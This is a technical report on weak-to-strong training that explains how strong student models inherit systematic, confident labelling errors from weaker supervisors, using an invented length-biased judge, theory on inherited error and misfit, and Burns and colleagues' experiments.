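# Systematic supervisor errors that label-checking methods miss in weak-to-strong training

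## Weak labels, strong students and the kinds of labelling error

In weak-to-strong training, a machine-learning model (the strong student) learns from labels produced by a less capable source (the weak supervisor), which may be a smaller model or a person. Researchers study it because they expect people to become the weak supervisors of more capable models. Developers of chat assistants already train their models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and people can judge answers well only when they are able to check them.

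Every weak supervisor gets some labels wrong. Some errors have no pattern, but others follow a rule that the supervisor applies with confidence, and a capable student can learn that rule along with the task. The usual tools for finding wrong labels look for examples that are hard for a model to fit, that receive low confidence, or that labellers disagree on. Errors that follow a rule may show none of these signs.

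### The set-up

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the arrangement the experimental form that most later work uses. The OpenAI team used pretrained language models, which had already learned from a large body of text before being trained on the task. Their procedure has three steps.

To make the supervisor, they first train a small pretrained model on the true labels of one half of a dataset. The supervisor then predicts labels for the other half, and these predictions are the weak labels. They split the dataset because the supervisor could reproduce memorised labels for items it was trained on. For language tasks, they also keep items that share a question or a premise in the same half. A weak label is often a probability. When the task is to compare two answers, the supervisor gives them scores s₁ and s₂, and the label is σ(s₂ − s₁), where σ is the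 sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A label of 0.97 means that the supervisor picked the second answer with high confidence.

Next they train the strong student on the weak labels, without indicating which are wrong. Last, they train the same strong model on true labels. Its accuracy after this training is the ceiling, the level the model could reach with faultless supervision. Experimenters can measure the ceiling because they have true labels, but someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can check cannot.

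The three accuracies combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student trained on weak labels − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of test items, the student trained on its labels on 85%, and a student trained on true labels on 90%. The supervisor's student has recovered five points of the ten-point gap between the other two, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 would mean that it matched the student trained on true labels, and a PGR of 0 that it did no better than its supervisor. PGR depends on how many answers are right, not on which ones. The student at 85% would have the same PGR whether it avoided a quarter of the supervisor's errors of every kind or all the errors of one kind and none of another.

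### Random, class-dependent and instance-dependent errors

Researchers studied wrong labels long before weak-to-strong training, and they sort labelling errors by what the errors depend on. Here, y is an item's true label, ỹ is the label it received, and x is its features, such as the words of a question or the pixels of an image.

Random errors affect every item with the same probability δ. With K classes, each wrong class is equally likely, so P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = δ/(K − 1) for every j other than i. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) define this as "symmetric" noise in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*.

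The probability of a class-dependent error depends only on the item's true class: P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = P(ỹ = j | y = i). Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*: a labeller is more likely to confuse a dog with a cat than with a fish. Under this model, every dog has the same chance of being mislabelled as a cat. With K classes, a K × K transition matrix of fixed probabilities describes these errors completely.

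When errors are instance-dependent, the probability of each label, P(ỹ = j | y = i, x), depends on the item's features as well as its true class, so two items of the same class can have different chances of a wrong label. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) give the example in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* of a blurred X-ray, which is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a sharp one. Each entry in the matrix is then a function of the input instead of a fixed number. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020) point out in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* that nobody can estimate K² arbitrary functions from a finite set of noisy labels without further assumptions. Song and colleagues gave this complexity as the reason most of the algorithms in their survey dealt with errors that don't depend on the features. Burns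 and colleagues classify their own weak supervisors' errors as instance-dependent.

In principle, labelling the same items many times can distinguish these kinds of error. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) uses a test of this sort, labelling the items in ten rounds and counting how often each is mislabelled. Random and class-dependent errors affect different items in each round, while instance-dependent errors recur on the same items.

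Instance-dependent errors can be random or systematic. A radiologist who guesses whenever an image is blurred makes instance-dependent errors, because blur raises the chance of a mistake, but the guesses follow no pattern. A colleague who reads every blurred image as pneumonia may make as many mistakes, but they are systematic, meaning that similar items get the same wrong label. Anyone who has seen a few of the colleague's mistakes can predict the next one.

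### Confident, systematic, easily learned

Burns and colleagues warn of weak labels with "systematic errors that are easy to learn". Being systematic and being easy to learn are two properties of an error. Confidence is a third, and it matters here because several of the checks depend on it. The three are easy to confuse because they occur together in the worrying cases, but each can occur alone.

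An error is *confident* if the supervisor gives the wrong label a high probability. For example, a supervisor that looks answers up in a printed key with a few dozen misprints might report every answer with full certainty, including the misprinted ones. The misprints follow no rule, so a student could reproduce them only by memorising each one.

An error is *systematic* if it follows a rule in the way just described. For example, a supervisor that adds long numbers might drop a carry whenever one particular run of digits appears, while putting its confidence at 55%. The same sums go wrong every time, so the error is systematic even though the supervisor's confidence is low. If the student is a simple classifier on top of features that do not record carries, it cannot express the rule. Berthon and colleagues describe a milder and more familiar case, boundary-consistent noise, in which errors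 cluster near the boundary between two classes. Those errors have a pattern, but they occur where a well-calibrated supervisor would be least sure.

The third property concerns the student. An error is *easily learned* if the student can quickly learn, from the inputs it sees, what the supervisor will get wrong. An example with this property but not the other two has to be somewhat contrived. Suppose the supervisor labels each item by tossing a slightly biased coin and reports 51% confidence, and someone then pastes its label into the text the student reads. The errors are not confident, and they are not systematic because near-identical questions get opposite labels, but the student can reproduce every one by copying the pasted label. Burns and colleagues built prompts that included the weak label to study imitation at its easiest. Apart from such leaks, what a student learns quickly is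 a rule, so from here on "easily learned error" means a systematic error whose rule the given student can represent and picks up quickly.

The word "given" is essential because the labels alone do not determine whether an error is easily learned. That also depends on whether the student has the features that the rule needs. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), a student inherits the parts of a supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. A supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm its errors will do.

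### What the detectors measure

A trainer who suspects that some weak labels are wrong can try to identify the correct ones before or during training. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes this as a data-selection problem. A detector scores each label's reliability without access to the true labels, and four kinds of detector are in common use.

- Loss checks measure how badly a model in training fits the label it was given. The small-loss rule then treats the examples with low loss as correctly labelled, and in *Co-teaching*, by Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), two networks each pick such examples for the other to train on.
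- Confidence checks measure the probability that the supervisor, or the student, gives to the label.
- Agreement checks measure how often several supervisors give an item the same label, and estimate from this how far to trust each of them.
- Confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, measures the probability that a model which did not train on the item gives to each class, and flags the label if the most probable class to clear its own threshold is a different one. (The threshold for a class is the average probability that the model gives to that class over the items that carry its label.)

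All four assume that wrong labels look irregular. Han and colleagues rely on neural networks learning clean and easy patterns early in training, so that wrong labels keep a high loss for a while if they fit no pattern. In its account of the same method, *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) states explicitly that the wrong labels must not "form their own more dominant pattern". Confidence checks assume that a supervisor who gets an item wrong tends to be unsure about it. The classical agreement models assume that supervisors err independently of one another once the true label is fixed, so a shared mistake is a coincidence. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class, so all items in a class are equally likely to be mislabelled.

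The premise is roughly true for errors caused by fatigue or typing mistakes, and much of the literature on noisy labels developed around errors of about that kind.

### The judge that follows length

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A judge, human or machine, compares 10,000 pairs of answers and marks the better answer in each. In 4,000 of the pairs, one answer is much longer than the other, and the judge always picks the longer one with high confidence. The longer answer is worse in half of these pairs. The judge is always right on the other 6,000 pairs, so it makes 2,000 errors in total, an error rate of 20%.

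For comparison, a second judge also makes 2,000 errors, but they fall at random over all 10,000 pairs. The figures marked "about" are averages.

| | Judge that follows length | Judge with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 4,000 very unequal pairs | 2,000 | about 800 |
| Errors in the other 6,000 pairs | 0 | about 1,200 |
| Very unequal pairs in which the label favours the longer answer | 4,000 | about 2,000 |
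| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |

Neither accuracy nor a transition matrix can distinguish the two judges. Suppose that the order of the two answers is random, so the longer answer and the better answer each come first half the time. Then each judge mislabels 20% of the pairs whose first answer is better and 20% of those whose second answer is better. The two matrices are identical, and the difference between the judges appears only when the formula includes length.

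A formula from Zhu and colleagues shows what the difference amounts to. Let η(x) be the probability that the first answer in pair x is the better one, and η̃(x) the probability that the label favours it. Let ρ₊(x) be the chance of a wrong label when the first answer is better, and ρ₋(x) the chance when the second is. Then

η̃(x) = [1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)] · η(x) + ρ₋(x).

For the judge with random errors, both rates are 0.2, so η̃ = 0.6η + 0.2. If the first answer is certainly better, the label favours it with probability 0.8, and if it is certainly worse, with probability 0.2. The errors move the probabilities closer to 0.5, but the label is still more likely to favour the answer that is more likely to be better.

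When the first answer in a pair is much longer than the second, the judge that follows length always picks the first. It is never wrong when the first answer is better and always wrong when the second is, so ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 1. The bracket is then zero and η̃ = 1 for any η, so the label contains no information about which answer is better. The two rates sum to exactly 1 here, a case that Zhu and colleagues, like others in the field, exclude by assuming that the sum is less than 1 for every x.

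Besides lacking information, the labels of the judge that follows length also give the student a rule to learn. A third judge, who tossed a fair coin on the 4,000 unequal pairs, would have rates of 0.5 and 0.5, which also sum to 1, and would make about 2,000 errors there too, but a student would find no rule in those labels. The length rule has no exceptions, and it yields the 2,000 wrong labels in exactly the same way as the 2,000 right ones.

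This judge's errors are therefore confident and systematic. A student language model that reads both answers in full can also learn them easily, since length is among the simplest features to extract from a text. A student that sees only a fixed-length summary of each answer may be unable to learn the rule from the same labels. Burns and colleagues built a similar case by taking true labels and flipping those of the longest items, by number of characters, until the error rate matched that of a real weak model.

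The example is easier than real cases in one respect, because we know which feature misleads the judge. Burns and colleagues call their setting a particularly difficult debiasing problem because the bias in the weak labels is unknown. A trainer who receives the 10,000 labels has the pairs, the verdicts and perhaps a confidence for each, but nothing to show that length, rather than some other difference between the answers, is misleading the judge.

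## How a supervisor's errors pass into the student

Training on weak labels pushes the student to agree with its supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. A student that agreed perfectly would repeat every mistake and recover none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues found that students often do better, so something must prevent some of the errors from passing to the student.

### Why random errors cancel and rules do not

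The two judges described earlier each give 2,000 wrong labels in 10,000 pairs. To decide how much weight length deserves, a student in effect counts how often the label favours the longer answer in the 4,000 very unequal pairs. With random errors the count is 2,000, give or take about 25, because about as many errors push it up as down. With ten times as many pairs it would be 20,000, give or take about 80. The typical deviation falls from 0.6% of the unequal pairs to 0.2%, and it keeps falling as the data grow. The judge that follows length favours the longer answer in all 4,000 unequal pairs and would do so in all 40,000, so more data only confirm the rule that longer answers are better.

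The student learns the supervisor's mistaken rule because the rule, like the task, is a function of the input that takes a pair of answers and returns a verdict. Whatever allows the student to learn the task from the labels also allows it to learn the rule.

The student may not need many labels to learn the judge's rule. Suppose it chooses among 1,000 candidate rules, and every candidate except the judge's own disagrees with the judge on at least 10% of pairs. The chance that a given other candidate matches all of 100 labels is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the chance that any of them does is below 3%. A hundred labels are therefore usually enough to single out the judge's rule. The misprints in the printed key, by contrast, give a student no rule to apply to new questions.

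### The inherited error under squared loss

Li and Cai describe exactly what passes from the supervisor to one kind of student. Let f be the function that gives each item its true value. The supervisor's labels are g = f + e, where e is the error, and ‖e‖² is the mean of e² over all items. The student can represent only the functions in some space S, such as all weighted sums of the features that a frozen pretrained model computes. Training returns the projection of g onto S, which is the function in S closest to the labels in mean squared error.

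Every function splits into a part inside S and a part at right angles to it. Write Pe and Qe for these two parts of the error, so that ‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². With true labels the student would end at Pf and miss Qf. Its mean squared error would then be A = ‖Qf‖², the cost of the student's own limits, which it would pay even with a faultless supervisor. With weak labels it ends at Pf + Pe. Its remaining error consists of Pe, inside the space, and Qf, outside it, and since these are at right angles their squares add up:

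student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖²

gain over the supervisor = ‖Qe‖² − A

The inherited error is ‖Pe‖². If the supervisor's error has two perpendicular components, of sizes 2 and 1, its squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. With A = 0, a student that can represent only the larger component has a risk of 4, and one that can represent only the smaller has a risk of 1, even though the supervisor is equally accurate in both cases. Li and Cai's example has A = 2, which raises the risks to 6 and 3. The student with a risk of 6 is worse than its supervisor because it inherits 4 of the supervisor's 5 units of squared error and adds 2 from its own limits.

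The same framework applies to the judge that follows length. A pair scores +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is, and the judge's labels take the same two values. Each wrong label is off by 2, so the judge's mean squared error is 2,000 × 4 / 10,000 = 0.8. Suppose one student has a single feature equal to the true score, and another has that feature and a second one for length. The length feature is +1 or −1 in the very unequal pairs, depending on which answer is longer, and 0 elsewhere. Both students can represent the true score, so A = 0 for both.

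| | Student with quality only | Student with quality and length |
|---|---|---|
| Output after training | 0.6 × quality | 0.6 × quality + length |
| Inherited error, ‖Pe‖² | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Error left out, ‖Qe‖² | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Pairs judged wrongly | 0 | 2,000 |

The student without the length feature cannot express the rule. The wrong labels shrink its scores from 1 to 0.6 but never change their sign, so it judges every pair correctly. The student with the length feature repeats all 2,000 wrong verdicts. Its squared error is still lower than the supervisor's (0.56 against 0.8), but only because of the sizes of its scores. If the errors had been random, the weight on length would have gone to zero as the data grew, and both students would have judged every pair correctly.

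In a synthetic ensemble, Li and Cai measured the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student. It was 0.70 when the errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave this way.

The two formulas hold only for an exact projection. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and gradient descent that stops early both shrink the student's outputs. This shrinkage can offset the supervisor's error, so Li and Cai derive an extra term for these cases. In their example, the true value is 1 and the student halves its labels. The student outputs ½ when trained on correct labels and 1 when trained on labels of 2, so the wrong supervisor produces the better student, but only because the two faults happen to cancel.

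### Misfit

Earlier work reached the same geometry from a quantity that a trainer can compute. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define the misfit as the mean squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the weak labels. They prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The proof requires squared loss, a target that the student can represent, and a student that reaches the best possible fit over the whole population. The class of functions must also be convex, meaning that any mixture of two functions in the class is also in it. Under these conditions, training projects the supervisor's function onto the class, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. When the class is a linear space and A = 0, the misfit is ‖Qe‖² and the inequality becomes an equality. In the table above, the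 misfits are 0.64 and 0.24.

A student that reproduces the weak labels perfectly has a misfit of zero and has inherited all of the supervisor's errors. But a large misfit means a large gain only if the student can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues tested this by swapping the two models, which gave the student the poorer representation. The misfit then matched the accuracy that the student lost. Li and Cai's formula explains why. If the supervisor is nearly perfect, whatever the student leaves out is part of the truth, so the misfit is close to A and the gain is close to −A. A trainer therefore can't tell from the misfit alone whether the student has dropped errors or facts, and may have no way to tell without some true labels.

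Charikar and colleagues also tested the result on three datasets of molecular properties, where the student was a linear layer on a pretrained chemistry model and the supervisors were much smaller models. The gain followed the misfit closely. For one property, lipophilicity, they subtracted the misfit from the supervisor's error for each of eight supervisors, and the supervisor with the smallest difference produced the best student. The students' true errors were between 1.07 and 1.24, and each was above the corresponding difference, by 0.04 to 0.17. The inequality therefore held only roughly, as their second theorem allows when the target lies slightly outside the class and the data are finite.

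Squared loss is poorly suited to verdicts. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, when the class is convex. For non-convex classes, they prove it for mixtures of k strong models, with an extra error that shrinks to zero as k grows.

### Correction by neighbouring items

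Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study when a student classifier corrects a wrong label. Their answer depends on an item's neighbours, which for a text might be its paraphrases. A student is robust at an item if it gives the item and its neighbours the same label. If the supervisor mislabels a review but labels many of its paraphrases correctly, a student that is robust at that review can copy the error only by mislabelling the paraphrases too, which lowers its agreement with the supervisor's labels.

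The condition that makes this work is expansion. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled items that the student could get right. Its neighbours must make up more than c times as large a share of the wrongly labelled items as the set itself makes up of the correctly labelled ones. Let α be the supervisor's error rate within one true class, which must be below one half. For a student that is robust everywhere and fits the weak labels well enough,

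student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2).

When c = 0, the bound is trivial, because the student's error can never exceed its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's own error. When c is close to 1, the last term is negative and the bound can fall below α.

Lang and colleagues try this on film reviews. Their supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise gives no label. A student whose only input is the words in a review could reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two. They instead trained a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. This student corrected many of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but kept them on positive ones. Among the negative reviews that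 the rule covered, it mislabelled 11%, and the student got 4% wrong in the worst of five runs. Among the positive reviews, the rule mislabelled 33% and the student 35%. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to "overlap" points in the data, which contain both a pattern that the supervisor can use and one that only the student can use. According to the paper, the student learns most from these points.

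For the judge that follows length, the theorem's guarantee depends on which pairs count as neighbours. If the neighbours are only paraphrases that roughly preserve the lengths, every neighbour of a mislabelled pair is also mislabelled, so c is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. If they also include versions in which someone has trimmed the longer answer without making it better or worse, the trimmed pairs fall among the 6,000 that the judge labels correctly. A student that gives a pair and its trimmed version the same verdict cannot follow the length rule, but it would already have to treat length as irrelevant to give them the same verdict.

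### Penalties and pretraining

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how a student's penalties and pretraining can help it outperform its supervisor. In their simplest model, both are ridge regressions, and the supervisor learns from true values with random noise. The best penalty for the supervisor is σ²γ, where σ² is the variance of the noise and γ is the number of features divided by the number of training examples. The student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is smaller than this. In that case the supervisor has fitted some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can reduce the effect of that noise. If the student has more examples than features, any positive penalty that is not too large will work. If it has fewer, a further condition must hold and the penalty must fall within a limited range.

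This helps with errors that a supervisor makes by overfitting, but it does little about a rule like the length judge's, because an even penalty shrinks the weight on length by about the same proportion as the weight on quality. Moniri and Hassani also analyse uneven penalties, and find that a student whose penalties suit the task can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor. They suggest that a student could get such penalties from its architecture or from better pretraining. With the length judge, the student would need a heavier penalty on length than on quality, which amounts to a prior belief that length matters little.

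In their remaining model, the features themselves can change. The target has an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. A pretrained student learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels and keeps the hard part from its pretraining. This is an appealing account of why weak supervision works at all, but the easy part in the model is true. A false easy part, such as the length judge's rule, would reach the student by the same route.

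### What the student learns first

Few trainers run training until the fit is perfect. Stopping early keeps out whatever the student has not yet learned, so the order of learning matters. For a linear student that starts from zero and follows gradient descent on squared loss, the order has a simple formula. Take a direction in feature space along which the data have variance λ. After t steps of size h, the student has absorbed a fraction

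1 − (1 − hλ)ᵗ

of whatever the labels contain in that direction. Suppose length has variance 1, a subtle cue to quality has variance 0.05, and the step size is 0.1. After 20 steps the student has absorbed 88% of the length component and 10% of the subtle one. After 200 steps it has all of the first, to within rounding, and 63% of the second.

A student stopped at step 20 would therefore learn most of the rule but little of the cue. Early stopping works against errors in directions the student learns slowly, and an irregular set of misprints has most of its weight in those directions. According to Moniri and Hassani, Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student network much wider than its supervisor can outperform it only with early stopping. But early stopping does not help with an error that the student learns in the first few steps.

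Neural networks learn in a similar order. They tend to fit functions of a few prominent features before more intricate ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Shortcut learning happens when a prominent feature predicts the training labels although the task is about something else. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the standard example of photographs in which cows mostly stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background.

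In ordinary shortcut learning, the labels are correct, so if a student has learned to identify animals by their background, a photograph of a cow in a desert is evidence against that shortcut. A weak supervisor that also judges by background would label the cow a camel. The only kind of example that could have corrected the student then reinforces the shortcut. Likewise, the length judge labels every long, bad answer as good, which reinforces a preference for length.

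### Training under spurious correlations

Liu and colleagues work out when a student can still beat a supervisor that learned from unbalanced data. Each item belongs to a majority group (cows in pastures) or a minority group (cows in deserts). The supervisor learns from labelled data with a minority share η_ℓ, then labels new data with a minority share η_u for the student. Both models can represent the true function, but the student represents the group in fewer dimensions and so needs fewer examples.

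When η_u = η_ℓ, the student beats its supervisor if it has enough weak labels. When the two shares differ, it can lose however many weak labels it has. The formulas are short when the two models represent the group in unrelated ways and weak labels are unlimited. Let m measure how far apart the groups lie in the supervisor's representation, let p, which is at least 2, grow with the number of dimensions that the supervisor spends on the group, and let the test data contain both groups equally. Then, up to a common factor,

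supervisor's error = p + (0.5 − η_ℓ)² m

student's error = 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² m.

When η_ℓ = 0.4, η_u = 0.1, p = 2 and m = 20, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. If η_u were also 0.4, the student's error would be 1. The supervisor's errors in the two groups largely offset each other over the mix of groups it learned from, but over a different mix they leave a remainder that the student can represent and therefore learns.

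Balancing the student's data can therefore reduce its gain over the supervisor, even though balancing is a common remedy for shortcuts. Liu and colleagues also observed this in experiments on four image datasets, in which they froze the pretrained vision models and trained only the final classifier. When the supervisor had learned from the original, unbalanced data, students outperformed it if their own data were equally unbalanced. The gain shrank as the researchers balanced the student's data, because balancing adds items of the kind that the supervisor labels worst.

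Their own remedy is to retrain the student on the items it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the label less than usual. Average accuracy rose in 67 of the 70 combinations they report, with mean relative improvements of 4.3% to 11.7%, depending on the dataset. Where the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and the student's data were balanced, the selection worked largely by discarding minority items. This moves the mix back towards that of the supervisor's training data and does not correct the labels on the discarded items.

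The supervisor error modelled in the theory is also milder than the length judge's. In the formulas, the common factor is proportional to the noise in the supervisor's own training labels and shrinks as the supervisor is trained on more of them, so enough labelled data would make the supervisor perfect. The length judge has learned a rule that more data of the same kind need not correct.

### Where fine-tuned language models depart from the theory

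Most of these results assume that the student's features stay fixed and that training adjusts only a linear layer on top. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features as well. The space S then moves during training, so the set of errors that the student can represent changes too. A student that began without a usable length feature may build one if that helps it fit the labels. Li and Cai explicitly exclude nonlinear fine-tuning and any procedure that retunes its settings for each set of labels, which practitioners often do. Fine-tuning also starts from pretrained weights instead of zero, and it usually stops well before the best fit that the misfit theorem assumes.

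How much this matters is uncertain. Moniri and Hassani analyse the linear case because they cite evidence that the features of large models often barely change in fine-tuning. They also point out that Burns and colleagues got considerably larger gains by updating the features than by training a linear layer alone. Charikar and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern in some experiments with non-convex classes. For language models, it seems safest to use the inherited-error formula to judge which errors are likely to pass to the student, but not to predict how much of them will.

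Lang and colleagues' theorem does not require the student to be linear, but its conditions are hard to check. They measured expansion with a heuristic, on a linear classifier and a two-word rule. Listing the neighbours of a long answer to a technical question would be harder.

### Must a strong enough student copy its supervisor?

If a student inherits the errors it can represent, a stronger student should inherit more, because it can represent more. In the limit, S contains every function, so A falls to zero, ‖Pe‖² rises to ‖e‖², and the student matches its supervisor exactly, with a PGR of 0. The argument is valid, but it requires unlimited data, enough capacity and no opposing prior.

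Under cross-entropy, the best possible student reports the probability of each weak label, so it learns errors that follow a rule but not random ones. When the supervisor's errors are random, the better answer is still the more probable label in every pair. The student therefore prefers the better answer, and the supervisor's error rate only affects its confidence. When the supervisor is a judge that chooses answers by length, a student that reproduces its labels also reproduces its mistakes.

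Fitting the data forces a student to agree with the judge everywhere only if the data are unlimited, with labels on every kind of pair. With 10,000 labels, many functions fit equally well, so a student could memorise the 2,000 wrong labels as exceptions and still judge new pairs by quality. This gives little protection when the judge's errors follow a simple rule, because a student that favours simple functions will learn the rule rather than a list of exceptions well before it has used all the labels.

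*Capacity.* A student may be unable to represent its supervisor's errors even if it is larger. A human judge may be influenced by the layout of a page, which a student that reads plain text never sees. A small model may have quirks that are hard for a larger model trained on different data to reproduce. But a student can learn errors based on length, because length is visible in plain text.

Suppose the student's prior gives odds of a million to one that the labels follow quality with 20% random errors, rather than favouring the longer answer when the lengths are very unequal and the better answer otherwise. Each time a label in a very unequal pair favours a longer but worse answer, the odds shift towards the length view by a factor of 1/0.2 = 5. Nine such labels shift the odds by a factor of almost two million, enough to outweigh the prior, and the judge supplies 2,000 of them. A prior of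 fixed strength therefore only delays the copying. To prevent it, the prior must rule out the length view entirely, or the trainer must limit how far the labels can move the student, by stopping early or using a penalty that does not fade as the data grow.

The student in this calculation can identify the better answer, and training doesn't change that judgment. The labels change only its estimate of which answer the trainer will mark as correct. Real training runs use limited data and stop early, and their students start with substantial prior knowledge, so the theory is consistent with any outcome from fully copying the supervisor's errors to fully correcting them. Only experiments on language models can narrow this range.

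## Experiments on students that imitate their supervisors

Burns and colleagues measured how far real students copy their supervisors. They used models from the GPT-4 family that had been pretrained only, the largest with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tested these models on 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions; on chess puzzles, where the model has to give the best next move; and on reward modelling, where it predicts which of two chat answers a person preferred. With plain training on weak labels, the PGR of the largest students was often above 0.5 on the language tasks. On chess it ranged from almost zero to more than 0.4, depending on the gap between supervisor and student, and on reward modelling it was usually about 0.1.

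PGR alone cannot show whether a student copied its supervisor. A student may fall short of its ceiling because it learned the supervisor's mistakes, or only because it learned less from noisy labels than it would have from clean ones. The team therefore also looked at which answers the student and supervisor shared, and at how accuracy changed during training.

### Agreement beyond the supervisor's accuracy

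Agreement is the share of test items on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. If a supervisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 80%. A student that was right 85% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the supervisor's, would agree with it on 71% (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15). Agreement above 80% therefore means the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes more often than chance would explain.

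Burns and colleagues found high agreement on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes, and it was often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, agreement also reveals how many of the errors the student has copied. If a is the supervisor's accuracy and q is the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats, then

agreement − student's accuracy = (1 − a)(2q − 1).

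Suppose the student in the example scores 85% and agrees with its supervisor on 87% of the questions. Then 0.02 = 0.2 × (2q − 1), so q = 0.55. The student repeats more than half of its supervisor's mistakes even though it is more accurate. With the confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own predictions, agreement fell below the student's accuracy in a few settings. On yes-or-no questions, this means q was below one half.

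### Overfitting before the end of one epoch

In the reward-modelling runs, the students trained for a single epoch (one pass through the training data), so they saw each comparison only once. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the epoch ended. Overfitting usually happens when a model sees the same examples repeatedly and memorises them, but that cannot explain this fall, because no example was repeated. The most likely explanation is that the student was learning something about the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples.

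To estimate how much this imitation hurt performance, Burns and colleagues found the point in each run where accuracy on true labels was highest. On reward modelling, stopping there would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR. On the language tasks, it would have added 15 points compared with the end of training, and 10 points compared with stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaked. A trainer without true labels could use only the held-out weak labels to choose when to stop, which would recover about 5 of the 15 points. This would be expected if the held-out labels contain the same mistakes, because a student learning those mistakes would still seem to be improving. As the team acknowledges, all these gains may be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy test scores favours lucky ones.

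They also tried direct ways to discourage copying. Stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates, which all limit how freely training can change the model, brought no significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students reproduce those labels less well, especially early in training, but didn't raise their final accuracy. Lower agreement helps only if the student disagrees with its supervisor on the items that the supervisor gets wrong.

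A further test suggests that students' internal features contain more information about the right answers than their answers reflect. On a subset of the language tasks, the team trained students on weak labels, froze them, and then used true labels to fit a linear classifier to their internal features. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, noticeably higher than the students' own answers. The same kind of classifier on the original pretrained model reached 72%, and full training on true labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's features.

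### Larger students repeat fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although larger students should copy more if a student inherits whatever errors it can represent. The trend was strongest on the items the supervisor got wrong, and it held when the team measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Overall agreement also fell with student size in chess and reward modelling. Early stopping does not explain the trend, because the chess and reward-modelling runs did not use it, and the language runs stopped where accuracy on weak labels peaked, a stopping point that favours copying.

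Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not easily fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. They cite related findings from knowledge distillation, where a model trained on another's predictions often fails to match them closely despite having the capacity to do so.

Larger students may agree with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes because the errors are hard to copy, but the measurements do not rule out the simpler explanation that these students know more to begin with. On a yes-or-no question, a student that agrees with a mistaken supervisor is also mistaken, so falling agreement on those items means only that larger students get more of them right. Suppose a small model trained on true labels would get 60% of these items right and a large one 90%, and that training on weak labels lowers each model's accuracy by 20 points.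 The large student would then agree with 30% of the supervisor's mistakes and the small one with 60%, although the weak labels had reduced their accuracy by the same amount.

Chess partly avoids this problem, because a student can disagree with a wrong move by choosing a different wrong move. When the supervisors were very small, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the students grew, so larger students seem to have copied their supervisors less without finding many more of the best moves. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model without further chess training.

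Burns and colleagues doubt that the trend will last. Their students had no particular reason to have learned what mistakes a small language model makes, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. The researchers therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic, and in an appendix they test what happens when the supervisor is easy to copy.

### Supervisors that use a subset of the student's features

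The first of these tests uses SciQ, a set of science questions. Burns and colleagues passed the questions through a mid-sized model and recorded its d internal features for each one. Each supervisor is a linear classifier trained on only the first k features. The student can use more, so it can reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with true labels and labelled 13,000 others for the student.

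The students hardly improved on their supervisors and agreed with them on many more test questions than the supervisors got right. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training included a light penalty on large weights.

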